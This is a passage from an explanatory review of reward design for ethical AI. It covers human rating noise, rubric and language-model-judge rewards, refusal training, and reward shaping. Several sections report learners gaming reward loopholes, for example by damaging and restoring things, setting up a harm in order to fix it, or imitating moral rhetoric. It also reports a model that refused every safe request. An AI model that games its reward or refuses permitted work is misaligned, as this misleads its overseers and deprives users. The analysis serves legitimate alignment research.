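Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, which loses the information that two options are close. Afsharrad and colleagues keep them, but their middle label covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure which is better". The difference matters in ethics because the program can choose either of two equally good actions, but if raters can't tell which is better, the designer may want a person to decide. Giving raters a separate button for each answer would solve this.

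### Would the same person give the same answer?

People often choose differently when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. When their first answer was "slightly better", the figure was 59%. This second figure is based on only 29 comparisons and could be off by 18 points either way, but it suggests that the labels meant to record small differences are among the least reliable.

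Ratings can be inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the PluriHarms data, about 17% of paired ratings for requests that differed only in wording were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ratings can also conflict with choices. Psychologists have long known that people sometimes choose one option but give the other a higher number.

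Averaging would remove these errors if they were random. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than less consistent ones, and that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, since someone who rates almost everything 100 is also very consistent.

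Raters also use scales differently: one may stay between 40 and 60 while another uses the full range from 0 to 100. The designer can rescale each person's ratings to the same average and spread, but this also erases real differences if some people hold stricter standards. A person's use of the scale can also drift. A mediocre action may look good after a run of terrible ones, and raters who watch a system improve may start to expect more of it. Having raters score the same few anchor actions at intervals helps detect this drift.

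Differences between cultures are harder to detect because each person may answer consistently. One group may take a "fair" division of energy to mean equal comfort, while another may think those who produced the energy should keep most of it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question can't reveal such differences. The designer has to ask people how they understood the criterion, or test whether it works the same way in different groups.

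In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue that a dataset of correct moral labels is often impossible to obtain because moral judgments vary with the person, the time and the context. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that both the choice of raters and the rating scale can change how a trained model behaves. A designer should therefore say whose judgments a reward represents. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, for example, the judgments came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

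### How fine should the scale be?

Even when people understand the question in the same way, their ratings vary, which limits the differences a designer can detect. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15 for each action. The designer wants to detect a true difference $\delta$ of 0.05 between two actions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding the difference. If different people rate the two actions, the number of ratings per action is

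$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.0225}{0.0025} \approx 141$$

The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

| True difference | Ratings per action |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 141 |
| 0.01 | 3,532 |

With 20 ratings per action, as in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the designer could reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more, or 13 points out of 100.

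Fewer people are needed when each person rates both actions, because their general harshness or leniency cancels out. If the ratings of the two actions have a correlation of 0.5, about 71 people are enough. Comparisons also cancel out harshness and leniency, but by the same standard it still takes about 194 choices to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split.

Individual raters therefore don't need a very fine scale. Rounding to steps of width $w$ adds about $w^2/12$ to the variance of a rating. Compared with a continuous scale from 0 to 1, the designer needs about 23% more ratings with five levels but only about 4% more with eleven (steps of 0.1), so going from eleven levels to a hundred would save very few ratings.

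The averages should keep their decimals, since rounding them would bring back the thresholds that make a binary reward hard to learn from. But the designer shouldn't treat a gap of 0.02 as evidence of an ethical difference when the data can only support gaps of 0.13 or more. If ten actions are equally good and each has 20 ratings, the highest average will be about 0.05 too high by chance, and a program that maximizes the score will choose that action.

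A learner that improves in small steps needs finer distinctions than human raters can make. One solution is to combine ratings with measurements. People could rate households that use 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% more energy than average, and a formula could fill in the scores in between. A household that cut its excess from 20% to 19% would then earn a slightly higher reward, even if no rater could tell the two apart. This assumes that nothing morally important happens between the rated points, such as a neighbour losing power at 15%.

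People also can't rate everything a program does. The 26 buildings in the energy grid take 26,000 actions in 1,000 hours, and 141 ratings per action would total almost 3.7 million. The designer has to collect judgments on a sample and train a reward model to estimate the rest. Those estimates become less reliable as the program tries actions unlike those people have judged.

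## Scoring actions with written criteria and language-model judges

A designer can write down criteria for a good action and have a language model check each one, instead of collecting a rating for every action. Language models are the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In most of this research the learner is also a language model, so the situation is a user's question and the action is a whole answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews how this method has extended reinforcement learning to tasks that have no automatic check of the answer.

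### From criteria to a reward

Researchers call the list of criteria a rubric, the word for a teacher's marking scheme. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set of criteria for a particular question, each covering one aspect of the answer, such as correctness or safety. Training usually takes five steps:

1. Someone writes the criteria.
2. They give each criterion a weight, which is negative if meeting it makes the answer worse.
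3. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.
4. A formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the highest possible total.
5. The learner writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

(Chaput's AJAR also counts points for and against an action, but it checks them with fixed conditions on measurements.)

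Suppose a user's elderly father has scraped two parked cars in a month but insists on driving, and the user asks whether to hide the keys. One answer explains why the danger to other people outweighs what the father would lose, then suggests hiding the keys and telling him they are lost. Another points out the danger and recommends a driving assessment, but leaves out what life without a car would mean for him.

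| Criterion | Weight | "Hide the keys" | "Get an assessment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the danger to other people | +3 | yes | yes |
| Considers what the father would lose | +2 | yes | no |
| Explains which consideration matters more, and why | +3 | yes | no |
| Suggests an outside opinion | +2 | no | yes |
| Advises deceiving the father | −2 | yes | no |
| **Total** | | **6** | **5** |

The highest possible total is 10, so the two answers receive rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. A binary reward for meeting the whole rubric would give both answers 0. With the graded reward, adding a sentence about the father's independence raises the second answer's reward from 0.5 to 0.7. This scoring doesn't require anyone to write an ideal answer first.

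The formula matters as much as the weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, calculate separate shares for the positive and negative criteria and subtract one from the other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|}$$

Here $w_i$ is a criterion's weight and $j_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The first answer now gets $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ and the second still gets 0.5, so their order reverses. The example has only one negative criterion, so meeting it subtracts a full point whatever its weight. A designer may well want to penalize deceit that heavily, but here the penalty depends on how many other negative criteria the rubric contains.

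### Ranking refusals with yes-or-no questions

Mu, Helyar and colleagues developed an early version of this method at OpenAI to teach models when and how to refuse dangerous requests (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). Human raters had caused unexpected problems. Some raters favoured replies to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use in other countries. The first model trained on the human comparisons refused every safe request in the test set, because the comparisons contained too few examples in which refusing was wrong.

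Mu and colleagues split OpenAI's policy into simple propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user", because they had observed that language models judge propositions like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. Accuracy still depended on the size of the judge. The largest model they tested judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

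Rules then sort the replies into classes. If the model should refuse a request, an ideal reply apologises briefly and declines, a less good one declines but scolds the user, and an unacceptable one supplies the dangerous content. That gives an order but no numbers. To get numbers, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of known rank for each request and adjusted the weights to reduce this loss for every pair:

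$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

$R$ is the total reward, which also includes a separate score for helpfulness. If a scolding refusal has a reward of 2.0 and an ideal one has 2.4, the loss is 0.6. The loss falls to zero once the gap reaches one point. The required gap is the same for every pair, so it is no bigger between a scolding refusal and bomb instructions than between an ideal refusal and a scolding one.

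The judge also doesn't have to give a plain yes or no. Mu and colleagues use the probability that it assigns to "yes". Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, had already used a judge's probabilities as training targets when the judge compared two replies. Researchers call these targets soft labels. (Mu and colleagues' complaint about Constitutional AI is that its principles are so general that the judge has to decide for itself what counts as harmful.)

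Soft labels make the reward finer-grained, because a reply's score rises as soon as the judge assigns a lower probability that it scolds the user. But like the immorality scores in the text adventure games, these probabilities measure confidence instead of severity, a difference that matters most for rare, serious harms. In one variant, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal reply, 1/3 for one with minor flaws of style and −1 for one with forbidden content. If the judge rates a reply as 60% likely to be ideal, 30% likely to have minor flaws and 10% likely to contain forbidden content, the reply scores $0.6 + 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.6$. A reply that certainly has only minor flaws scores 0.33, so the learner would choose the riskier reply. Lowering the weight for forbidden content from −1 to −4 would reverse that choice.

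The main experiment compared three models on requests that experienced researchers had labelled:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 averages the first two columns using the harmonic mean. The rule-based model leads the helpfulness-only model by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so this could be due to chance. Its advantage is much clearer on 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of conversations, where 96.0% of its replies had no unsafe content, compared with 69.3% for the helpfulness-only model.

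F1 also gives needless refusals and unsafe replies equal weight. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, the model trained on human ratings performs best if an unsafe reply is considered more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal.

### Replacing refusals with safe answers

A year later, OpenAI stopped treating each request as something to either refuse or answer in full. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

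The new training scores the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One judge rates its safety $s$ from 0, for a severe or definite violation of the policy, to 1. Another rates its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, with credit for explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s$$

With some made-up scores, it works like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
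|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safer options | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a useful borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The learner now has a good option between refusing and complying. But the reply in the last row earns more than the fully safe reply above it, so the learner will accept a small violation for a large enough gain in helpfulness. The product also gives the same score, 0, to a useless but harmless reply and a dangerous one.

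Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training was safer on requests whose intent was unclear and about as safe on other requests. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2.

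Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy give better evidence. They compared the two models' replies to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. The new model also gave a third fewer replies that they rated clearly unsafe, which is the effect a penalty graded by severity should have.

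This comes closer than the energy-grid experiments to testing a graded ethical reward against a binary one. But it doesn't isolate the reward's effect, because OpenAI also changed the example answers the model learned from beforehand.

### One sum or one overall mark

A judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with adding up the criteria. A language model wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. When the criteria were added up, the reward was the weighted share that the answer met, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. When the judge gave a single mark, it scored the answer from 1 to 10.

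The overall mark did best, with gains over a judge with no rubric of up to 31% on a medical test and 7% on multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain may be more trustworthy, because the model that judged the medical test had also assigned the rewards during training.

Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed sum brittle but easier to interpret. One likely reason it is brittle is that criteria interact. If an answer recommends both seeing a doctor and taking a fatal dose, the sum still gives full credit for recommending the doctor. An overall mark from the judge can account for the fatal dose, but the designer can't see how the judge weighed the two recommendations. The overall mark may also conflict with the judge's own answers on the separate criteria. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), a judge's verdicts on a set of rules conflicted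 with its rule-by-rule verdicts at a rate of 0.709, which extra training reduced to 0.375. The paper treats both kinds of verdict as legitimate standards and argues that the designer should choose between them openly.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested changes to the rubrics. Models trained with all the criteria scored 37.2%, and those trained with only the essential ones scored 34.9%. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. In this setting, using more criteria improved scores, but weighting them didn't. This may not carry over to ethics, where one rare violation can matter more than everything else in the answer and still barely affect an average.

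Their most useful result for ethics is that rubrics written without a reference answer still gave most of the benefit of rubrics based on one. A model trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9%. Rubrics written without a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%, and rubrics based on one raised it to 35.9%.

### Criteria for moral questions

*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt so far to write such rubrics for ethics. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. A team of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, with weights from −3 to +3. The largest group, 39%, asks whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, and another 24% ask whether it explains how they bear on one another. An answer should get 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative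 one, and 0 in the opposite case. (The printed formula multiplies each weight by its own sign, which would reward harmful advice, but the text makes the intention clear.)

The project also shows that language-model judges have become cheap. The most accurate one scored 77.5 out of 100 for agreement with an expert and cost $156 for 7,176 decisions. Another scored 76.3 and cost $1.91. At those prices, checking ten criteria for each of the energy grid's 26,000 actions per 1,000 hours would cost about $5,700 with the first judge or $70 with the second.

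One objection to rubrics is that they reward whatever is easiest to write down. A judge can check whether an answer mentions the father's independence much more easily than whether it shows any understanding of what driving means to him. Mu and colleagues partly concede this and suggest using rules for faults that are easy to detect and human comparisons for qualities that are hard to define.

Making the criteria more specific can deny credit to answers that make the right moral point. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that many of MoReBench's criteria did this by demanding too much at once, for example by requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane". They had one language model rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms and another review the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

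The new scores may be fairer, but they have less resolution. All 13 models now score between 84.2 and 91.8, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0 while the far larger GPT-5.4 scores 89.9. A learner that starts at 89 can raise its score only a little, even if its moral advice could still improve a lot. A designer could regain some resolution by having the judge rate each criterion on a scale, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does.

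Language models can also help write the criteria. Zhu and Lazar report that rubrics from three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of the points in the experts' rubrics. The models' rubrics also had more than twice as many points of their own as the experts' rubrics did. Many of these additions concerned how to reason, for example by separating facts from assumptions, so not all of them are new moral considerations. A model could still draft a rubric for a person to correct, which is easier than thinking of every consideration alone.

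Zhang and colleagues used MoReBench's rubrics for training. GPT-5 was too expensive to judge every answer, so they trained a small model to imitate its judgments. The small model's judgments matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on ordinary dilemmas but only 69% of the time on questions that asked for a particular moral theory. With the best training method, one learner's score rose from 0.37 to 0.67 and another's from 0.44 to 0.69. These gains show that models can learn to satisfy moral criteria, but the scores don't measure whether people would find the advice better.

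The formula also changes the relative importance the experts gave to the criteria. An average MoReBench rubric has about 21 positive criteria and two negative ones. Because the formula calculates a separate share for each group, a typical negative criterion lowers the score by half a point, while a typical positive one raises it by a twentieth.

Zhang and colleagues also found that high-scoring moral answers resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems did. They conclude that moral training doesn't need special methods to preserve diversity. But answers that satisfy the same 23 criteria are bound to make many of the same points, so the similarity may come from the rubric rather than morality.

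### Scoring the reasoning or the conclusion

When nobody knows which conclusion is right, a judge can score the reasoning instead. *MoReBench* tests whether its rubrics can do this without favouring one side. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. The difference was not significant, although a test with 30 cases could miss a small bias. Scoring only conclusions would also miss differences in reasoning, because a model can give the same moral verdict as people without giving similar reasons (*Agreement Is Not Alignment*, 2026).

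Scoring the reasoning may teach a learner to imitate the language of good reasoning without reasoning well. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that ordinary training already has this effect, because answers that invoke human rights and universal principles receive high rewards whether or not the model has absorbed those principles.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested the idea directly at Google DeepMind. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. A small language model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical viewpoint, then compared every pair for quality. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. The model changed as follows on other tests:

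| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its moral judgment didn't improve and by some measures got slightly worse. The reward favoured words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more strongly than any other feature of style measured. This is one experiment with a small model that served as its own judge, so a stronger independent judge might do better. But it is good evidence that better-rated arguments don't automatically lead to better verdicts.

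How much this matters depends on what the system does. Someone who asks for advice can use a good analysis even if they reject its conclusion. But if a household's program takes its neighbours' energy, the neighbours go cold however good the program's reasoning is. A designer can score the reasoning and still include a few criteria that penalise clearly bad conclusions, as the rubric for the car keys does with deceit. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that current rubrics still can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

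### Length, order and style

Judges also respond to features unrelated to ethics. Longer answers can score higher even when the judge makes no mistakes, because they have more chances to meet each criterion. One version of the MoReBench score corrects for this by dividing a model's average score by the average length of its answers in thousands of characters. A model that averages 0.8 with 2,000-character answers drops to 0.4, below a model that averages 0.5 with 1,000-character answers.

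That correction may be acceptable for comparing models, but it would badly distort the rewards for individual answers. It would raise a 50-character answer's score from 0.05 to 1.0. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use a safer correction. They compare an answer's length with that of the other answers to the same question and subtract a penalty proportional to the difference, so a slightly shorter answer gains only slightly.

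When a judge compares two answers, the order in which it reads them can also change the result. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured this on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. Swapping the order reversed their small judge's preference in 35.1% of the pairs that people found nearly equal, and in 22.7% of the pairs where people had the strongest preference. For a larger judge, the figures were 16.6% and 2.6%. During training, the judge therefore compared each pair in both orders, and a reversal counted as a tie.

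This removes the effect of order, but the judge still handles small differences poorly. Even when the larger judge chose consistently on a nearly equal pair, it agreed with people only 57% of the time. A learner that improves in small steps produces many such pairs, so much of its reward will be noise. Using the learner as its own judge made the judgements less consistent. The small judge failed to pick a consistent winner in 33.5% of all pairs before training and 47.3% afterwards.

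*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that using several judges reduces the effect of each judge's quirks but doesn't eliminate biases that they share. The paper therefore recommends checking the trained models separately for shared biases. Its method also drops the answers that judges disagree on most, which could remove a case where one judge spotted a danger that the others missed. Learners can also exploit the criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looks for rubrics that make this harder.

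### Whose morality the criteria express

Whoever writes the criteria decides what counts as good. Of MoReBench's 53 experts, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. A second expert reviewed each rubric, which helps catch one person's idiosyncrasies but not assumptions that both experts share.

Human ratings have the same problem, and written criteria at least make the assumptions visible. *QA-LIGN* (2025) splits a set of principles into separate questions, so a designer can see which principle an answer violated. The designer can also change the principles or their weights without retraining a reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* similarly attaches adjustable weights to criteria drawn partly from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. People can object to a particular criterion, although the designer still decides whether to change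 it.

Other researchers try to avoid imposing a single morality. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a model to apply a moral framework chosen by the method's user to cases the model hasn't seen. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards answers that cover several distinct moral perspectives. This suits advice, since the person asking can weigh the perspectives and decide. A program that allocates a household's energy would still have to choose who gets the last of it, even if it could describe five views on who deserves it.

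## Rewarding improvement and penalising deterioration

Formulas, rules, people and language models can score an action or the situation it leads to. When nobody knows how high the score could go, a designer can reward the change in the score instead. A household that raises its neighbourhood's score from 0.4 to 0.5 has made an improvement, whether the best possible score is 0.6 or 1. But a learner adds up rewards over time, so some ways of rewarding improvement teach it to make things worse first and then improve them.

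### The new score minus the old one

The simplest reward for change subtracts the score before the action, $s_t$, from the score after it, $s_{t+1}$:

$$R_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$$

Without discounting, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$(s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_T - s_{T-1}) = s_T - s_0$$

A reward based only on change does not penalise time spent in a bad state. Suppose two households each have a day to raise the comfort of a cold home from 0.4 to 0.7. One does it in the first hour and the other in the last. Both earn 0.3, although the second left people cold for 23 hours longer.

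Discounting changes this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the early improvement is still worth 0.3 but the late one is worth only 0.027. Discounting also makes it slightly profitable to raise the score to 0.7 and let it fall back to 0.4, which earns $0.3 - 0.27 = 0.03$. That looks like a loophole, but a household that raises the score and keeps it there earns the full 0.3. The 0.03 is just credit for one better hour. In general, if the grid runs indefinitely, the discounted sum rearranges to

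$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (s_{t+1}-s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t s_{t+1} \;-\; s_0$$

Because the learner can't change the starting score $s_0$, rewarding the plain difference in scores with discounting favours the same policies as rewarding the new score at every step.

### Paying for gains but not charging for losses

The real loophole appears when improvements earn a reward and declines cost nothing. Each cycle between 0.4 and 0.7 then earns 0.3. A household that repeats the cycle every two hours collects a discounted total of about 1.58, compared with 0.3 for one that improves once and stays there. It could cut a neighbour's supply just to restore it. (The household that hoards energy so that it can give some away exploits a similar flaw.)

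In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move earns $-1$, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn $2 - 1 = 1$ in total, so without discounting, a learner that goes back and forth for long enough can earn more than the reward for reaching the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that is given a bonus for getting the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball to collect the bonus repeatedly and never tries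 to score.

People create the same loophole when they give the rewards themselves. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Participants could respond to each step with anything from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). A dog could earn a net reward by walking up the path and cutting back through the garden to where it started. This six-step loop earned 1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. When 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 still rewarded the loop on the last day.

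The likely explanation is that people use praise to tell the learner that a step was correct, not to give it something to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues mention two remedies for a dog that does try to collect praise in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The owner can reward the dog only when it enters the house, or punish backward steps enough to offset the rewards for forward ones. Rewarding only arrival gives up the graded reward, because the dog gets nothing for coming closer.

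### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to use reward shaping, which means adding a reward for progress to an existing reward so that the system learns faster. Using the plain change in score from one step to the next as the added reward is risky, because when future rewards are discounted, it amounts to an extra reward for high scores, which can outweigh the original reward.

The cause is that the scores in the middle no longer cancel. A score of 0.7 counts as a gain with weight $\gamma^t$, but one step later, when the learner subtracts it as the old score, it has the smaller weight $\gamma^{t+1}$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by multiplying the new score by the discount factor:

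$$F_t = \gamma s_{t+1} - s_t$$

Both weights are now $\gamma^{t+1}$, so the middle scores cancel again and the total over $N$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N s_N - s_0$$

Researchers call a score used in this way a potential. In the cycle from 0.4 to 0.7 and back, the first step gives a reward of $0.9 \times 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.23$. The second gives $0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.7 = -0.34$, or −0.306 after discounting, for a total of −0.076. A household that stays at 0.4 for two hours gets $-0.04 - 0.036$, which is also −0.076. The endpoints and the number of steps determine the total, so the household gets no extra reward for going to 0.7 and back.

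Shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best. The proof starts from the equation that the best action values satisfy, where $R$ is the original reward and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what may happen next:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr]$$

Write $\Phi(s)$ for the potential of situation $s$. Subtract it from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

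$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\bigr]$$

The terms $R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ are the shaped reward. So $Q^* - \Phi$ satisfies the same equation for the shaped reward as $Q^*$ does for the original one, and that equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions.

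The guarantee also means that shaping alone favours no policy, which is a problem for a designer who has no other reward. If $R$ is always 0, so is $Q^*$, and every action in a situation has the same shaped value, $-\Phi(s)$. For example, a household that stays at 0.4 forever loses 0.04 an hour, for a discounted total of −0.4. One that rises to 0.7 and stays there earns 0.23 in the first hour and then loses 0.07 an hour, so its total is also $0.23 - 0.63 = -0.4$.

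Something else has to make good situations worth reaching, and the obvious candidate is the score itself, paid at every step. A household that stays at a score of $s$ then earns $s/(1-0.9) = 10s$ in the long run. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is a situation's true long-run value, so $10s$ is a reasonable choice. Adding the shaping to the new score gives

$$s' + 0.9 \times 10s' - 10s = 10\,(s' - s)$$

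This is ten times the plain difference. When a task runs indefinitely with discounting, the plain difference already combines a reward for high scores with shaping, so a designer can use it on its own. The program needs to observe the old score, or at least whatever determines it; otherwise the same action in what looks like the same situation will earn 0.3 in one hour and −0.1 in another.

Wiewiora (2011) explains that, given the same experience, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose action values start at $\Phi(s)$ instead of 0. The potential is thus an initial guess about which situations are good, and experience can correct it.

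The guarantee can fail when training runs stop after a fixed time, because the last term, $\gamma^N s_N$, depends on what the learner did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the learner prefers the second ending whenever the discount factor is above about 0.1. Grześ recommends setting the potential to 0 wherever a run stops.

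For groups of agents, the guarantee is that shaping neither adds nor removes Nash equilibria, which are situations where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. This includes bad equilibria, so if none of the 26 buildings can gain by cutting back alone while the others over-consume, shaping won't change that.

### What to compare an action with

The previous situation is only one possible baseline. A designer can choose among several, and a learner can game each of them:

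| Baseline | A reward of 0 means | How a household could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous situation | Nothing changed | Damage something and repair it, if damage costs too little |
| Doing nothing | The action made no difference | Cause a delayed problem, then get credit for solving it |
| Other households | As good as the neighbours | Make the neighbours look worse |
| Its own past average | As good as usual | Behave badly for a while to lower the bar |
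| Several attempts at the same task | As good as the other attempts | Repeat a fault in every attempt, so that it costs nothing |

The difference rewards for groups of agents compare each agent's action with doing nothing. An agent can exploit this baseline if the comparison starts after the agent has set up a harm that it can then prevent. Suppose a household stores energy at noon that its neighbours will need at one o'clock. Nobody is colder yet, so the action scores 0. At one o'clock, the neighbours' comfort would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 if the household did nothing, so it earns 0.3 by returning the energy. The designer can remove this reward by simulating inaction from before noon, but then needs a model that stays accurate for longer.

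Inaction can also be too good to beat. On over-consumption alone, for example, no action can improve on doing nothing.

Comparing a household with its neighbours makes its reward depend on their behaviour. A household that uses 1,200 watt-hours is 20% above an average of 1,000. If the average rises to 1,100, the household is only 9% above it without having changed anything. If everyone doubles their consumption, all the percentages stay the same.

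Comparing a household with its own past avoids this problem, but each improvement raises the score the household must beat to earn another reward. A household that has held a score of 0.7 for weeks receives a reward of 0 each hour, and so does one that has held 0.4. The program can still learn, because it earned a reward when the score rose. But the designer can no longer tell from the current rewards which household is behaving better.

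### Scoring several attempts at the same task

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a method for training language models that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares a group of answers to the same question. An answer's advantage, which determines how much training promotes or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score and the standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores are spread. Because all the answers respond to the same question, none benefits from having had an easy one. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary constant that scores learned from human comparisons can contain in each situation.

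Here are three groups of eight answers:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 0 | 0 for every answer |
| Four at 0.50, four at 0.51 | 0.005 | −1 and +1 |
| Four at 0, four at 1 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |

In the first group, the model learns nothing about which answers are better. With a binary reward, this happens whenever none of the eight answers is good enough.

But the second group shows that GRPO can undo much of the intended benefit of a graded reward. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a gap of 0.01 the same training signal as a gap of 1. If the small gap is just noise from the judge, the model learns from that noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the training updates is inversely proportional to the variance of a group's scores.

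The division also hides how serious a fault is. If seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0 because it is cruel, the cruel one gets an advantage of about −2.6. That strong penalty is useful, but an answer that scores 0.99 when the other seven score 1 gets the same −2.6.

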